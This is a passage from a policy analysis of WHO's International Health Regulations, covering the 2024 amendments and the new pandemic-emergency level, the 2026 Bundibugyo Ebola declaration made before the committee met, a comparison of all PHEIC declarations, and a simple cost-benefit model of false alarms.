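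If the treaty takes effect, the Director-General's choice of alert level will determine when manufacturers must set aside part of their production for WHO. Countries that expect to depend on WHO's share will want an early declaration, and some governments that have bought vaccine for their own people may want a late one. The new definition is a better basis for vaccine contracts than the influenza phase that European governments used in 2009, because it covers strain on hospitals as well as the spread of disease. But a declaration would redirect a fifth of the world's vaccine, so it will attract more lobbying than one that leads only to advice.

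### Eleven rejections, mostly for lack of time

The Assembly adopted the amendments to the IHR by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting. WHO formally notified states on 19 September, and the amendments took effect for most parties exactly a year later. Unusually, an amendment binds every state that does not reject it in time.

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them did so because their constitutions or procedures required domestic approval, usually by parliament, which they could not complete by the deadline. Germany told WHO that it "greatly regrets" having to reject the amendments. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* had praised them as a historic result and listed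 the new warning level among the improvements. Canada wrote that it supported the amendments and needed time to finish its own process.

Governments had partly caused this problem in 2022, when they shortened the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to ten so that reforms would take effect sooner. That left parliaments little time to act. Several other states with the same problem, including France and Ireland, accepted the amendments and used a separate clause that gave them up to a year longer to adjust their laws.

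Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons. Israel mentioned only "the continuation of the current circumstances", and Italy's letter gave no reason. The United States gave its reasons publicly. In *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*, Kennedy and Rubio (2025) objected on grounds of national sovereignty. HHS's accompanying press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the amended rules would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions.

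That claim is wrong because temporary recommendations are still only advice. The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* reports Tedros's reply that WHO cannot mandate lockdowns. A more reasonable worry about sovereignty is that domestic governments and courts treat WHO's declarations as justification for restrictions, as many did during COVID-19. A government can address this by changing its own law.

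The list of rejecting states has since changed. Rebel News reports that the amendments took effect for Canada on 19 May 2026. New Zealand, which had a later deadline because it had rejected the shorter timetable of 2022, rejected the amendments in 2026. *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* (McLennan, 2026) reports that the country's health and foreign ministers made the decision without asking the cabinet and gave different explanations. The health minister's explanation was again that New Zealand had not completed its domestic procedures.

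For a state that has rejected the amendments, a pandemic emergency is legally just a PHEIC. This matters little as long as the IHR attach the same duties to both. It could still confuse the public if WHO announced a pandemic emergency and some of the largest countries did not recognize the term.

### A clearer signal, or one more reason to wait

The main argument for the new level is that most governments did not react to the PHEIC in February and March 2020. People know the word "pandemic", and a Director-General can now use it with a legal definition. The definition should also spare WHO another dispute like the one over H1N1, about whether WHO had changed the word's meaning, because governments adopted the new definition and WHO's staff cannot edit it.

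The case against the higher alarm rests on the same weeks. Many governments waited in 2020 even though no higher alarm existed, and they could now wait for one. Before 2025, WHO could tell a hesitant minister that a PHEIC was its highest alarm. Now the minister can reply that WHO has looked at the outbreak and decided it is not a pandemic emergency. WHO will decide this for most PHEICs, because most dangerous outbreaks do not threaten hospitals in many countries at once. As a result, an Ebola outbreak that could still kill thousands of people may look like a lesser emergency.

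The new level creates no legal reason for delay, because the Director-General decides on the PHEIC first and can declare it while evidence for the higher level is still limited. Governments and donors would cause delay if they made their plans or money conditional on the higher level. They can avoid this by tying early measures, such as testing, stockpiling masks and tracing contacts, to the PHEIC or their own risk assessment, and waiting for a pandemic emergency only before large vaccine orders and other steps that are expensive to reverse.

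The new level will probably help WHO explain a catastrophe that is already visible but do little to make it raise the alarm sooner. The next committee that faces an unfamiliar virus, incomplete data and a nervous government will still have to choose between recommending a PHEIC and recommending nothing, as the committee did in January 2020.

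## Bundibugyo Ebola, 2026: a declaration before the committee met

Early on Sunday 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. A laboratory had identified the virus only two days before, and no Emergency Committee had met. This declaration was the first under the amended Regulations, which also required Tedros to decide whether the event was a pandemic emergency. He decided it was not. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points.

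The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire species of Ebola virus behind the epidemics of 2014 and 2018. Researchers first identified it in Uganda in 2007, and it had caused only two known outbreaks since. According to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, it generally killed 30 to 50 percent of patients in those outbreaks. No regulator had approved a vaccine or treatment for it.

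### From unexplained deaths to a declaration

The outbreak was discovered in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the Congolese province of Ituri. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) dates the first cluster of unexplained deaths there to April. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* gives most of the later dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
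|---|---|
| 5 May | WHO hears of severe illness and deaths in Mongbwalu, including deaths of health workers |
| 14 May | a Congolese traveller dies in Kampala, the capital of Uganda |
| 15 May | the national laboratory in Kinshasa finds Bundibugyo virus in 8 of 13 samples; Uganda confirms that the traveller had it; both countries declare outbreaks |
| 16 May | Uganda reports a second case in Kampala |
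| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC |
| 19 May | the Emergency Committee meets |
| 22 May | Tedros issues temporary recommendations |

The declaration came quickly, but Anaïs Legand of WHO's emergencies programme thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier, according to *WHO*, an article on the news site Health Policy Watch (Anderson, 2026). Fighting in Ituri had driven more than 100,000 people from their homes, including health workers. The early symptoms also resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common there.

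Laboratory testing caused further delay, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which promotes faster development of tests, drugs and vaccines (IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026)). The provincial laboratory in Bunia used the standard rapid test for Ebola, which works best for the Zaire species, and got negative results. Samples then had to go 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, to the only laboratory in the country that could detect Bundibugyo virus. IPPS puts the whole detection gap at four weeks.

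The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the IHR, under which WHO supports countries' surveillance but does not replace it. That is a fair account of the rules, but it does not explain the ten days between the alert on 5 May and the laboratory result. According to *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, several warning signs were already visible in that period, including clusters of deaths among health workers and heavy traffic across the Ugandan border.

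Völkerrechtsblog attributes part of the delay to cuts in American aid. The United States had cancelled about 80 percent of its development agency's global health awards, and thousands of community health workers lost their jobs as a result. When reporters repeatedly asked Tedros about the cuts, he said it would be very difficult to attribute the delay to funding alone, because staff had used the wrong test. That explains why the laboratory in Bunia missed the virus, but not why nobody alerted WHO in April, when people were already dying. Community health workers might have helped then.

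Officials could have found the event notifiable without identifying the virus, because an unexplained illness that kills health workers is both serious and unusual. But before the cases in Kampala, Tedros would have had much less evidence of a risk to other countries.

### An argument from uncertainty

Few cases had been confirmed when Tedros declared the emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement announcing his decision, lists 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri as of 16 May, plus the two confirmed cases in Kampala.

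Tedros had to show that the event was extraordinary, and he did so largely by arguing that these numbers were too low. He acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus and how far it had spread, and then gave reasons to suspect a much larger outbreak:

- eight of the first 13 samples, which came from several areas, were positive;
- the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, and Uganda reported them within 24 hours;
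- reports of people with matching symptoms were increasing, and there were clusters of deaths across Ituri;
- at least four health workers had died, which suggested that the virus was spreading in clinics.

The Kampala cases are the strongest of these signs that the outbreak was large. If only a few dozen people in Ituri had been infected, two unconnected cases would have been very unlikely to appear in a foreign capital within a day of each other. The share of positive samples is weaker evidence of the outbreak's size, because doctors usually test the patients who look most likely to have the disease, but it does suggest that many of the 246 suspected cases were real. Tedros also cited insecurity in Ituri, frequent population movement, and the lack of an approved vaccine or drug.

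The other two parts of the definition were easier to establish. The virus had already crossed a border, and Tedros considered Congo's neighbours at high risk. He wrote that the event required international coordination, partly to find out how large the outbreak was. He did not discuss whether a declaration would bring any benefit, the question that had dominated the committee's refusals in 2018 and 2019.

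Missing information supports a declaration only if there is some reason to think the outbreak is worse than reported. Otherwise every unexplained cluster of illness would qualify. Here there were several such reasons, and later counts soon supported them. By 20 May, WHO knew of almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths. WHO (2026) reported 344 confirmed cases in Congo by 3 June. The increase in confirmed cases came partly from new infections and partly from laboratories catching up on earlier ones.

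Haste led to one mistake. The original statement listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, in someone who had returned from Ituri. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day. The determination did not depend on that case, since the patients in Kampala were enough to establish international spread. But a similar error could change the decision when the evidence is less clear, and a committee meeting two days later would have had the corrected result.

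### Could he declare without the committee's advice?

Tedros told the World Health Assembly on 19 May that no Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, and that he "did not do this lightly", according to a transcript published by the United Nations in Geneva. He said he had acted under Article 12, after consulting both countries' health ministers, because he was worried about the scale and speed of the epidemic.

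His decision made a tension between two paragraphs of Article 12 matter in practice. Under paragraph 2, once the affected state agrees with the Director-General's "preliminary determination", he asks the committee only for its views "on appropriate temporary recommendations". But paragraph 4 lists the committee's advice among the things he "shall consider" when determining whether an event is a PHEIC.

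Tedros relied on paragraph 2, which he cited in the first sentence of his statement. He also listed what he had considered, in wording close to that of paragraph 4, but left out two of its five items: the Annex 2 decision instrument and the committee's advice. Leaving out Annex 2 hardly matters, because he introduced the list with "inter alia" and so may have considered it, and because the facts in the statement easily support "yes" answers to its questions on seriousness, unusualness and spread. He could not have considered the committee's advice because the committee had not yet met.

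The best argument for his reading is paragraph 3, under which the question of whether there is a PHEIC goes to the committee if the affected state disagrees. That provision would be largely redundant if the committee had to advise on the same question every time. On his reading, the committee helps settle the question when a government objects, and advises on practical measures when it does not. Paragraph 4 would then require the Director-General to consider the committee's advice on whether there is a PHEIC only if the committee has given some.

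The argument against him is that paragraph 4 makes no such exception and applies to every determination, whether or not the affected state agrees. The word "preliminary" also suggests that a final decision comes later, and the committee's meeting is the obvious step in between. The same objection applies to his finding that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, because that finding depends on the same five matters.

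Commentators have done little to settle this. Völkerrechtsblog approves of the declaration's "procedural grounding" and notes that the Director-General could not act alone because he had to consult the affected states. It follows paragraph 2 closely and does not discuss paragraph 4. In 2019, by contrast, members of a WHO advisory group on infectious hazards wrote that the decision lies with the Director-General and "requires the input" of the committee, as quoted in KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation*. But they were defending the committee's refusals over Ebola, not interpreting an urgent case. Their article is also a poor guide to the law because it wrongly says that a declaration requires states to implement temporary recommendations.

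Tedros's reading seems slightly better because it explains why paragraph 2 limits the committee's task to recommendations. But it is open to challenge, and he should have added a sentence or two to the statement explaining why paragraph 4 did not prevent him from acting. Without that explanation, a future Director-General could cite the case as a precedent for skipping the committee whenever its advice might be unwelcome.

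But this shortcut works only if the affected state agrees, so it is least available when a government wants to play down an outbreak. Congo and Uganda appear to have agreed. The statement records only that Tedros consulted them, but he thanked both for their "frankness" about the risk to other countries. Congo's health minister had resisted a declaration in 2019, so Tedros probably could not have used the shortcut then.

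### What the committee could still decide

The committee did more on 19 May than paragraph 2 requires. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria, said its "prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was a PHEIC and whether it was a pandemic emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee's advice "aligned" with what Tedros had determined.

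When the committee met, the declaration was two days old and health ministers from around the world were discussing it in Geneva. Members who thought it was a mistake would have had to ask Tedros to withdraw it in front of those ministers. The committee's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the declaration was justified than the same advice would have been on 16 May. Members still had good grounds to agree, since WHO by then knew of 30 confirmed and more than 500 suspected cases in Congo.

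Tedros gained about two days by declaring before the committee met. The gain might have been smaller if he had called an urgent video meeting on 15 May, when the laboratory result came in. The extra time was useful mainly if people acted during it, and countries could already follow the advice in his statement while they waited for formal recommendations. Going first may have helped more by ensuring that nobody could hold up the declaration. Native News Online suggests that past criticism over delays may have influenced him. That is plausible after 2014 and 2019, although he did not give it as a reason.

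The committee had a clearer effect on the recommendations. In his initial advice, Tedros told countries not to close borders or restrict travel and trade, and wrote that such measures "have no basis in science". The formal recommendations of 22 May were more careful. In them, WHO said that "at the time" of issue it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. It added practical details, including a warning that the GeneXpert machines used across the region could not detect Bundibugyo virus.

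### Money, staff and borders

By 19 May, Tedros had approved $3.9 million from WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies, a reserve it had lacked in 2014. Within days of the declaration, 35 experts from WHO and Congo's health ministry had flown to Bunia with nearly seven tonnes of supplies. But according to The Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026), the Swiss health minister told the Assembly that WHO had lost about 21 percent of its budget, or nearly $1 billion, and cut hundreds of jobs.

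Outside help was modest at first. The European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. Germany promised about €160 million in broader development aid to Congo and Uganda for 2026 and 2027, but it is unclear how much of that would go to Ebola. Völkerrechtsblog reported in July that the response was still short of what it needed. For comparison, WHO had estimated that several months' work on the smaller 2019 epidemic would cost $98 million.

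By 1 July, health teams in Ituri and neighbouring North Kivu had identified 10,821 contacts of patients and were following up more than 80 percent of them. But 102 health workers had caught the virus by then, and insecurity kept teams out of some communities.

The declaration also triggered a countdown outside the IHR. IPPS, which tracks a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat, began counting on 17 May. On 24 August, day 99, WHO noted in new recommendations that clinical trials were under way but that regulators had approved no drug or vaccine for the disease (WHO's *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee* (2026)). A declaration can speed up approvals and funding, but it cannot make up for years of missing research on a rare virus. WHO's research lead had already said in May that doses of the most promising vaccine would take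 six to nine months just to reach a trial.

Some governments ignored the advice on travel almost at once. The American entry ban covered Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although WHO had not listed South Sudan as having detected the virus. Canada linked its suspension of immigration documents to the football World Cup. The United States also arranged to build a quarantine centre on a military base in Kenya, with American staff and only for Americans, but Kenya's High Court suspended the plan. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the IHR do not clearly cover such a facility, because Article 43 deals with measures a state takes at or within its own borders.

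It is impossible to tell how much the declaration contributed to these restrictions. It came two days after the first laboratory confirmation, so governments were reacting to both the declaration and the news of the outbreak. Aylward had argued after the West African epidemic that a PHEIC mainly frightens other countries. The events of May 2026 fit that view, but fear of Ebola might have led to the same restrictions without a declaration.

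### Eleven thousand cases, and still one country's epidemic

The epidemic grew despite the early declaration. The September figures come from *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*, and the November figures come from Tedros's opening remarks on 17 November.

| Date in 2026 | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 344 | 60 |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 |
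| 17 November | more than 11,000 | 5,400 |

The first three rows count confirmed cases in Congo, and the last may count cases somewhat differently. Even so, growth seems to have slowed in the autumn. By then, *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* could describe the epidemic as the second-largest Ebola outbreak since 1976, after the one in West Africa.

Uganda recorded only 20 confirmed cases, most of them in people infected in Congo, and its outbreak was officially over on 27 August. Both countries received the same alarm on the same day, but Uganda had no war in the affected area, and its first known patients were in hospitals in the capital. Its government also postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people. The contrast suggests that local conditions mattered much more than the date of the declaration, though nobody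 can say how many more people would have died if Tedros had waited.

The committee reviewed the epidemic again on 18 August. It praised Uganda but said that the rapid growth and geographic expansion in Congo were of "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO reports that Tedros agreed with the committee's advice that the event was still a PHEIC and still not a pandemic emergency. The number of cases had by then grown into the thousands.

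Tedros gave no reasons in his May statement for rejecting the higher level, but the definition's condition about wide spread in multiple states supports his decision. In August, Congo was the only country where the virus was spreading in the community. Uganda had shown that a neighbour could contain imported cases, and Ebola is easier to contain than a respiratory virus.

The point was less obvious in May, when WHO described the regional risk as high, because a high risk of wide spread is enough to meet the condition. The Regulations do not specify whether "high" means the same in that condition as in WHO's risk assessments. If it did, Tedros would have had to rely on the epidemic not meeting one of the other conditions, such as the requirement that health systems in those states be overwhelmed or at high risk of it. He could have avoided the ambiguity by explaining which conditions the epidemic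 did not meet.

Congo lost nothing in law from the finding, since the higher level carried no extra duties, but it may have lost some attention. Three days after the declaration, Anderson described a PHEIC as WHO's "second-highest level of alert", under an accurate headline that Ebola was not a global pandemic risk. Before the amendments, a reporter would have called the same declaration WHO's highest alarm. Since the higher level depends on spread to several states, an epidemic that stays in one country cannot reach it on its death toll alone.

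The committee met again in November, and on the 27th WHO (2026) announced updated recommendations and called for better security and faster research. Six months earlier, Tedros had named the fighting in Ituri and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment as reasons for alarm.

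## What the cases show together about speed, consistency and effect

Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs since the revised Regulations took effect in 2007. The table shows the time from WHO's first report or announcement of each event to the declaration.

| Event | First report | First committee meeting | PHEIC declared | Time from report to PHEIC | Committee's advice | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
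| H1N1 influenza | early April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 2–3 weeks | declare | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | no single report | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – | declare | still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | declare | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika and neurological disorders | about 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | about 2 months | declare | 18 November 2016 |
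| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | against three times, then declare | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | split, then declare | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, 2022 | May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | about 10 weeks | against, then split (nine against, six for) | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, 2024 | no single report | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | – | declare | 5 September 2025 |
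| Bundibugyo Ebola | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | agreed two days afterwards | still in force |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. Zika virus had reached Brazil well before December 2015, but the emergency concerned clusters of neurological disorders that seemed to follow it, so the table uses the date of WHO's alert about those disorders. Polio and the 2024 form of mpox were already circulating, and no single report marks the beginning of either event.

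Polio is also the oddest entry, because its "extraordinary event" has lasted more than twelve years. Its committee first argued that a resurgence of the virus threatened decades of eradication work, and has since argued that complacency could undo that work. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) reports 28 cases of wild polio by mid-September of that year, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

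### Committees that met without a PHEIC

Committees have met on at least three other events that never became PHEICs. The longest of these discussions concerned MERS, a coronavirus disease first reported to WHO in September 2012. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, count ten meetings between July 2013 and September 2015. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) gives two of the committee's reasons against a PHEIC: nobody had established that the virus spread from person to person, and outbreaks seemed largely confined to health-care settings. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because patients in a hospital outbreak usually infect one another. The committee probably meant that the virus did not keep spreading in the wider community.

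That was a better kind of reason than the one the committee on Ebola in eastern Congo gave in 2019, because it concerned the size of the danger rather than the usefulness of a declaration. But it did not rule out a risk to other states. South Korea had 186 confirmed MERS cases and 38 deaths in 2015. At its last meeting, the MERS committee warned that the world would "remain at significant risk for further outbreaks".

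The yellow fever committee met twice in 2016, the first time about four months after Angola had notified WHO of cases. According to Mullen and colleagues, the committee found a risk of spread to other countries and a need for more international support, but still advised that the outbreak was not a PHEIC. The outbreak could therefore have failed only the "extraordinary" part of the definition. The committee could have argued that yellow fever is a familiar disease with an effective vaccine, but the same is true of polio, which was declared a PHEIC in 2014.

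The remaining committee met once in 2018, on Ebola in the Congolese province of Équateur. It thought the response was "rapid and comprehensive" and likely to bring the outbreak under control, and the outbreak was controlled within months. That October, the committee on the next outbreak, in eastern Congo, reasoned in much the same way, but the result was worse.

WHO never convened a committee on the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 or the use of chemical weapons in Syria, although the Regulations cover chemical and radiation hazards. Outsiders can't compare these decisions with the others, because there are no committee statements about them.

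### Where the time went

In the slow cases, most of the delay usually came before any committee met. In West Africa, 136 of the 138 days passed before the first meeting. For MERS, almost ten months passed between the first notification and the first meeting. Committees tend to answer quickly once asked. Hardiman notes that the first one, in 2009, met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. Eastern Congo is the exception, with 77 days before the first meeting and 273 after it. Speeding up committees would have done little to shorten the other long delays.

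Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, looked further back, to the start of the H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika outbreaks. They divided each delay into the time before detection and the time from detection to the PHEIC. Across the three, they attributed 127 days to weak surveillance and 241 to slow political mobilization. They concluded that governments had worked hard to improve surveillance but had neglected political mobilization, the larger problem.

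Hoffman and Silverberg also considered seven hypotheses about what makes a response faster. Severity and geographic spread explained speed poorly, according to York University's *York U research explains why global responses to pandemics are too slow* (2018). H1N1 was the mildest of the three diseases but got the fastest declaration. It had reached three countries by then, whereas Zika had reached 21. Responses seemed faster outside holiday periods, and each declaration came within days of the first infections of US citizens. Hoffman and Silverberg suggest that harm to Americans may be a necessary condition for a global response.

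Three cases are too few to choose among seven explanations. In 2009, infections in Americans helped alert the world to the outbreak, apart from any political weight they carried. A Congolese pastor's infection in Goma prompted the July 2019 Ebola declaration.

In 2026, Bundibugyo virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months before a laboratory identified it, and Tedros declared the emergency two days later. Better surveillance would have saved far more time than a faster decision.

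### How consistently committees applied the definition

Mullen and colleagues read all 66 statements that committees issued on nine events between 2009 and early 2020. For each meeting they recorded whether the committee mentioned the three parts of the PHEIC definition and how it explained its advice. They also noted other factors, such as an approaching mass gathering or gaps in knowledge about the disease.

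They found that committees often did not say which parts of the definition an event met, and that similar facts counted differently from one event to another:

- The first Zika statement advised a PHEIC without mentioning any part of the definition, while the yellow fever committee acknowledged two parts and advised against.
- Ignorance about the virus helped make H1N1 and Zika extraordinary. MERS and COVID-19 were also poorly understood, but neither committee called its outbreak extraordinary.
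- For H1N1, polio and West African Ebola, it was enough that countries needed to coordinate. In the two Congolese outbreaks of 2018, committees treated the coordination already under way as a reason not to declare.
- The hajj counted as a reason to keep the polio emergency in force. The MERS committee did not cite it as adding to the risk of international spread, although MERS was centred on Saudi Arabia, where the pilgrimage takes place.

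The contrast between Zika and yellow fever is weaker than it looks. A statement that omits a criterion may only be badly written, and Mullen and colleagues accept that committees may have reasoned more carefully in private. Their analysis excludes press conferences, where chairs sometimes explained more. They also leave the word "potentially" out of the definition, as WHO's statement of June 2019 did. Restoring it makes the Zika declaration easier to defend and the refusals to declare emergencies over yellow fever and Ebola harder to defend.

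The 2025 study *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* extended the comparison to 101 statements from ten committees, up to November 2023. One researcher coded the statements by hand for recurring themes. The study confirms the inconsistency but finds that committees have explained themselves more fully since COVID-19, with statements averaging 2,992 words, up from 1,020 before the pandemic. The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three parts of the PHEIC definition clearly and substantively.

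Longer statements help readers but do not make the decisions more consistent. In early 2023 the COVID-19 committee advised keeping the emergency in force partly to "maintain global attention", a reason that is not in the definition of an emergency. When the mpox emergency ended that May, the committee's statement again lacked an explicit discussion of the three criteria.

The two studies also differ on the first case, H1N1. Mullen and colleagues report that the committee considered the event extraordinary, whereas the later study finds no explicit mention of this in the committee's advice to declare a PHEIC. Both may be right if one of them counted what the statement implied. This suggests that part of the apparent inconsistency depends on how generously a researcher reads a short text.

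Mullen and colleagues recommend that each committee give its evidence for each of the three criteria in turn and include someone trained in global health law. No such expert had sat on a committee by 2020. These changes would require almost no extra resources and would have exposed the gap in the committee's June 2019 reasoning before it was published. They would not settle what "extraordinary" means, since any agreed reading has to cover a new coronavirus, a mosquito-borne infection and the last few dozen cases of polio.

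### Law or politics?

Eccleston-Turner and Wenham's *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021) gives a less charitable explanation for the inconsistency. It compares declared emergencies with events that never became PHEICs, and argues that the legal criteria now seem secondary to the political purpose or effect of an announcement. The *Introduction* asks whether a PHEIC is a legal finding that must follow whenever an event meets the criteria, a political device for getting governments' attention, or an ambiguous mix of the two. Its opening example is COVID-19, which appeared to meet the criteria a week before Tedros declared it a PHEIC. Eccleston-Turner had already argued in *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (Opinio Juris, 2020) that WHO failed to interpret and apply its own rules properly in that case.

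The better evidence for this comes from the occasions when people gave reasons that the definition does not contain, such as the 2014 memo about a "hostile act" and the committee's remark in April 2019 that a declaration had no added benefit. Inconsistent decisions alone do not establish it, because honest people applying a vague definition would also be inconsistent. Eccleston-Turner and Wenham are right about those occasions, though much of the politics was worry about harming poor countries. The table gives little support to the cruder theory that WHO shields powerful countries. The fastest declaration before 2026 concerned an outbreak in Mexico and the United States, the declaration for China's outbreak took 30 days, and Congo, which did not want a declaration, went almost a year without one.

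*From PHEIC to PHECs* describes the power of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, to declare a public health emergency of continental security. The agency used it for mpox on 13 August 2024, one day before Tedros declared a PHEIC. Because Africa CDC can declare first, a long delay by WHO is now more embarrassing. But if the two ever disagree, donors will be able to follow whichever decision they prefer.

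### Do declarations raise money?

There is little evidence on funding, and most of it comes from single outbreaks. Duck of Minerva's *Pull the Alarm* (2020), a commentary on a political-science blog, says the July 2019 declaration had no clear impact on funding or attention. Tedros's complaint about money three months later is consistent with that, but neither is a measurement of the declaration's effect.

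Later emergencies show at least that a PHEIC does not ensure continued funding. According to WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025), the United States had pledged a third of the funds for the worldwide mpox response. The United States then paused its financial support while the emergency was in force. In November 2026, six months after the Bundibugyo declaration, Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reported funding shortages, strikes, and health workers unpaid since August. Congo was then finding 400 to 500 new infections a week.

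Comparing funding before and after a declaration would be misleading, because donors also respond to the worsening outbreak that prompted it. The comparison is somewhat more reliable for eastern Congo, where the outbreak grew only moderately between June 2019, when the committee advised against a declaration, and July, when it advised making one. A sharp rise in pledges over the following weeks would therefore suggest that the declaration had an effect, although donors might also have been responding to the case in Goma, which arrived at almost the same time.

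A declaration may also bring benefits other than donor money. Youngmee Jee, a member of the COVID-19 committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one purpose of that declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems and give WHO a framework for helping them. Four days after the declaration, WHO published a response plan that included faster research and development. WHO was presumably already working on the plan, given how quickly it appeared, but the declaration provided an occasion to publish it and an audience for it.

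### How often states ignore the advice on travel

The evidence on restrictions is better. By Worsnop's count, close to a quarter of states imposed travel or trade barriers against WHO's advice during H1N1 and the West African Ebola epidemic. In 2009, WHO recommended no restrictions related to the virus and asked only that sick people delay international travel, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

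After COVID-19, WHO can no longer expect most governments to follow its travel advice in a severe pandemic. *The adoption of international travel measures* finds that every WHO member state had adopted some travel measure within weeks of Tedros calling the outbreak a pandemic in March 2020. That count includes a wide range of measures, so it does not show that every state defied WHO. The study says only that many states imposed restrictions that WHO had advised against. It also notes that early and universal use of some measures, such as quarantine combined with testing, may have been justified on health grounds, in which case some of the governments that departed from WHO's advice were right to do so.

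It is not always clear what counts as defying WHO. In *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023), Worsnop and colleagues compared the travel and trade advice from all seven PHEICs up to 2023 and found it unclear, inconsistent and hard to relate to what the Regulations require. When a government cannot interpret the advice, it can hardly follow it and can easily claim that it did.

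These numbers do not show that declarations cause restrictions. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments banned travellers from southern Africa within days. The COVID-19 emergency was almost two years old by then and WHO declared no new one, so governments were reacting to the report itself. Withholding a PHEIC may therefore protect an affected country less than officials hoped in 2014 and 2019, since alarming news can lead governments to close borders even without a declaration.

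### When a false alarm is worth the cost

Most of the disputes above are about which mistake is worse, a needless alarm or a missing one. A small formula makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak will become a serious international epidemic unless countries act. If it would, an alarm now brings a net benefit *B* compared with silence. If it would not, the alarm costs *C*. The expected gain from raising the alarm is

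*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If, for illustration, *B* is 19 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. An official who declared an emergency every time the probability was exactly 5 percent would raise, on average, nineteen false alarms for every true one. The false alarms would lose 19 and the true one would gain 19, so the losses and gains would cancel out. At any higher probability, declaring does more good than harm on average. A sensible alarm system can therefore be wrong most of the time, and counting only its errors would make it look worse than it is.

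WHO's record does not fit this pattern. Critics have widely attacked only one of its nine declarations, H1N1, as a false alarm. For six of the twelve events described here, the committee's first answer was "no" or a split: MERS, yellow fever, the two Congolese Ebola outbreaks of 2018, COVID-19, and mpox in 2022. Three of those six later became PHEICs, which would be very unlikely if committees had held back only when the danger was below 5 percent. The sample is small, and a later PHEIC does not prove that an earlier one would have helped, but in practice the threshold seems to have been far above 5 percent.

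A high threshold is right if a false alarm does nearly as much damage as a true one prevents. When Briand called a declaration "sort of a death warrant" for a developing country, she was in effect claiming that *C* is large. Aylward's argument that declarations bring restrictions more reliably than help implies both a large *C* and a small *B*. Their critics mostly disagreed with them about the size of *C* and *B*, and the evidence on funding and borders is too weak to settle either.

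Automatic consequences can raise the threshold for sounding an alarm. Suppose that an alarm triggers border closures that do 4 units of harm whether or not the danger is real. *B* falls from 19 to 15 and *C* rises from 1 to 5, so the official must be at least 25 percent sure of the danger before warning anyone, up from 5 percent.

A consequence such as the vaccine contracts of 2009 can also be valuable in a real epidemic and expensive in a false alarm. The next table again uses invented numbers, and assumes that the benefits and costs of the warning and the purchase can be added together.

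| Decision | *B* | *C* | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn countries | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Order vaccine for everyone | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Warn, with the order following automatically | 39 | 11 | 22% |

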